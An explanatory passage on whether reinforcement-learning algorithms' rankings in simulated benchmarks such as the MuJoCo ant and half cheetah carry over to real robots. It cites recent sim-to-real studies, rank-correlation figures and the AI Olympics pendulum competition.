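Few experiments have directly tested whether an algorithm's rank on the benchmarks predicts its rank on real robots. No study appears to have ranked a set of algorithms on the half cheetah or the ant and then run the same set on several robots enough times to tell which algorithms performed better.

The closest evidence comes from *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a physical version of the ant for reinforcement learning research. When trained directly on the robot, SAC learned to walk in all five trials. When the researchers instead trained policies in simulation with SAC and copied them to the robot, the policies ranked differently than they had in simulation. The best policy in simulation could therefore be one of the worse ones on the robot. This result concerns individual policies, however, so two algorithms could still keep the same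 ranking on average.

Standard hardware would make such tests easier, but *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) points out that few open, easily reproducible robot set-ups are available for comparing control methods. The paper comes from the organisers of AI Olympics, a competition that uses a double pendulum, a harder relative of the inverted pendulum, and has included both a simulation stage and a hardware stage. In the 2026 edition, entrants worked on real pendulums over the internet. Learning algorithms compete against controllers that plan with equations, so the contest tests complete solutions rather than learning algorithms alone.

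There is more evidence for large robot models that learn mostly from recorded demonstrations. Their developers often build a simulated copy of the real task, so simulated results are much more likely to predict how the models rank on the real task than half cheetah results are.

| Study | What it ranked | Agreement between simulator and robot |
|---|---|---|
| *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) | Five trained models | Kendall correlation of 0.60 |
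| *H2RBench* (2026) | Four methods of learning from human demonstrations | Rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.85 in two settings |
| *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) | Five trained models | Spearman correlation of 0.40, then 0.97 after repairs to the physics |

A Kendall correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Five models form ten pairs, so a correlation of 0.60 means the simulator put eight of the pairs in the correct order.

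Correcting the simulator's physics matters most for the running tasks. The simulator had mishandled contacts between objects, and the model that ranked first in simulation came fourth on the robot. After the researchers corrected the contacts, the simulated ranking matched the robot's almost exactly. The numbers are small, and the models in third and fourth place on the robot differed by only one success in 30. Still, the result fits Recht's suspicion about MuJoCo's smoothed contacts. To test this, researchers could rerun an old comparison with more accurate contacts and see whether the same algorithm still performs best.

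A direct test on hardware is also feasible. At three hours per run, as on the UR5 arm, ten runs of each of five algorithms would take 150 hours, half the time Lynnerup and colleagues spent on TRPO and PPO. Ten runs per algorithm would be enough to confirm only differences larger than the typical spread between runs. Recent hardware studies often have fewer. For example, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports experiments with SAC on a race car, an arm and a four-legged robot, with three seeds for each.
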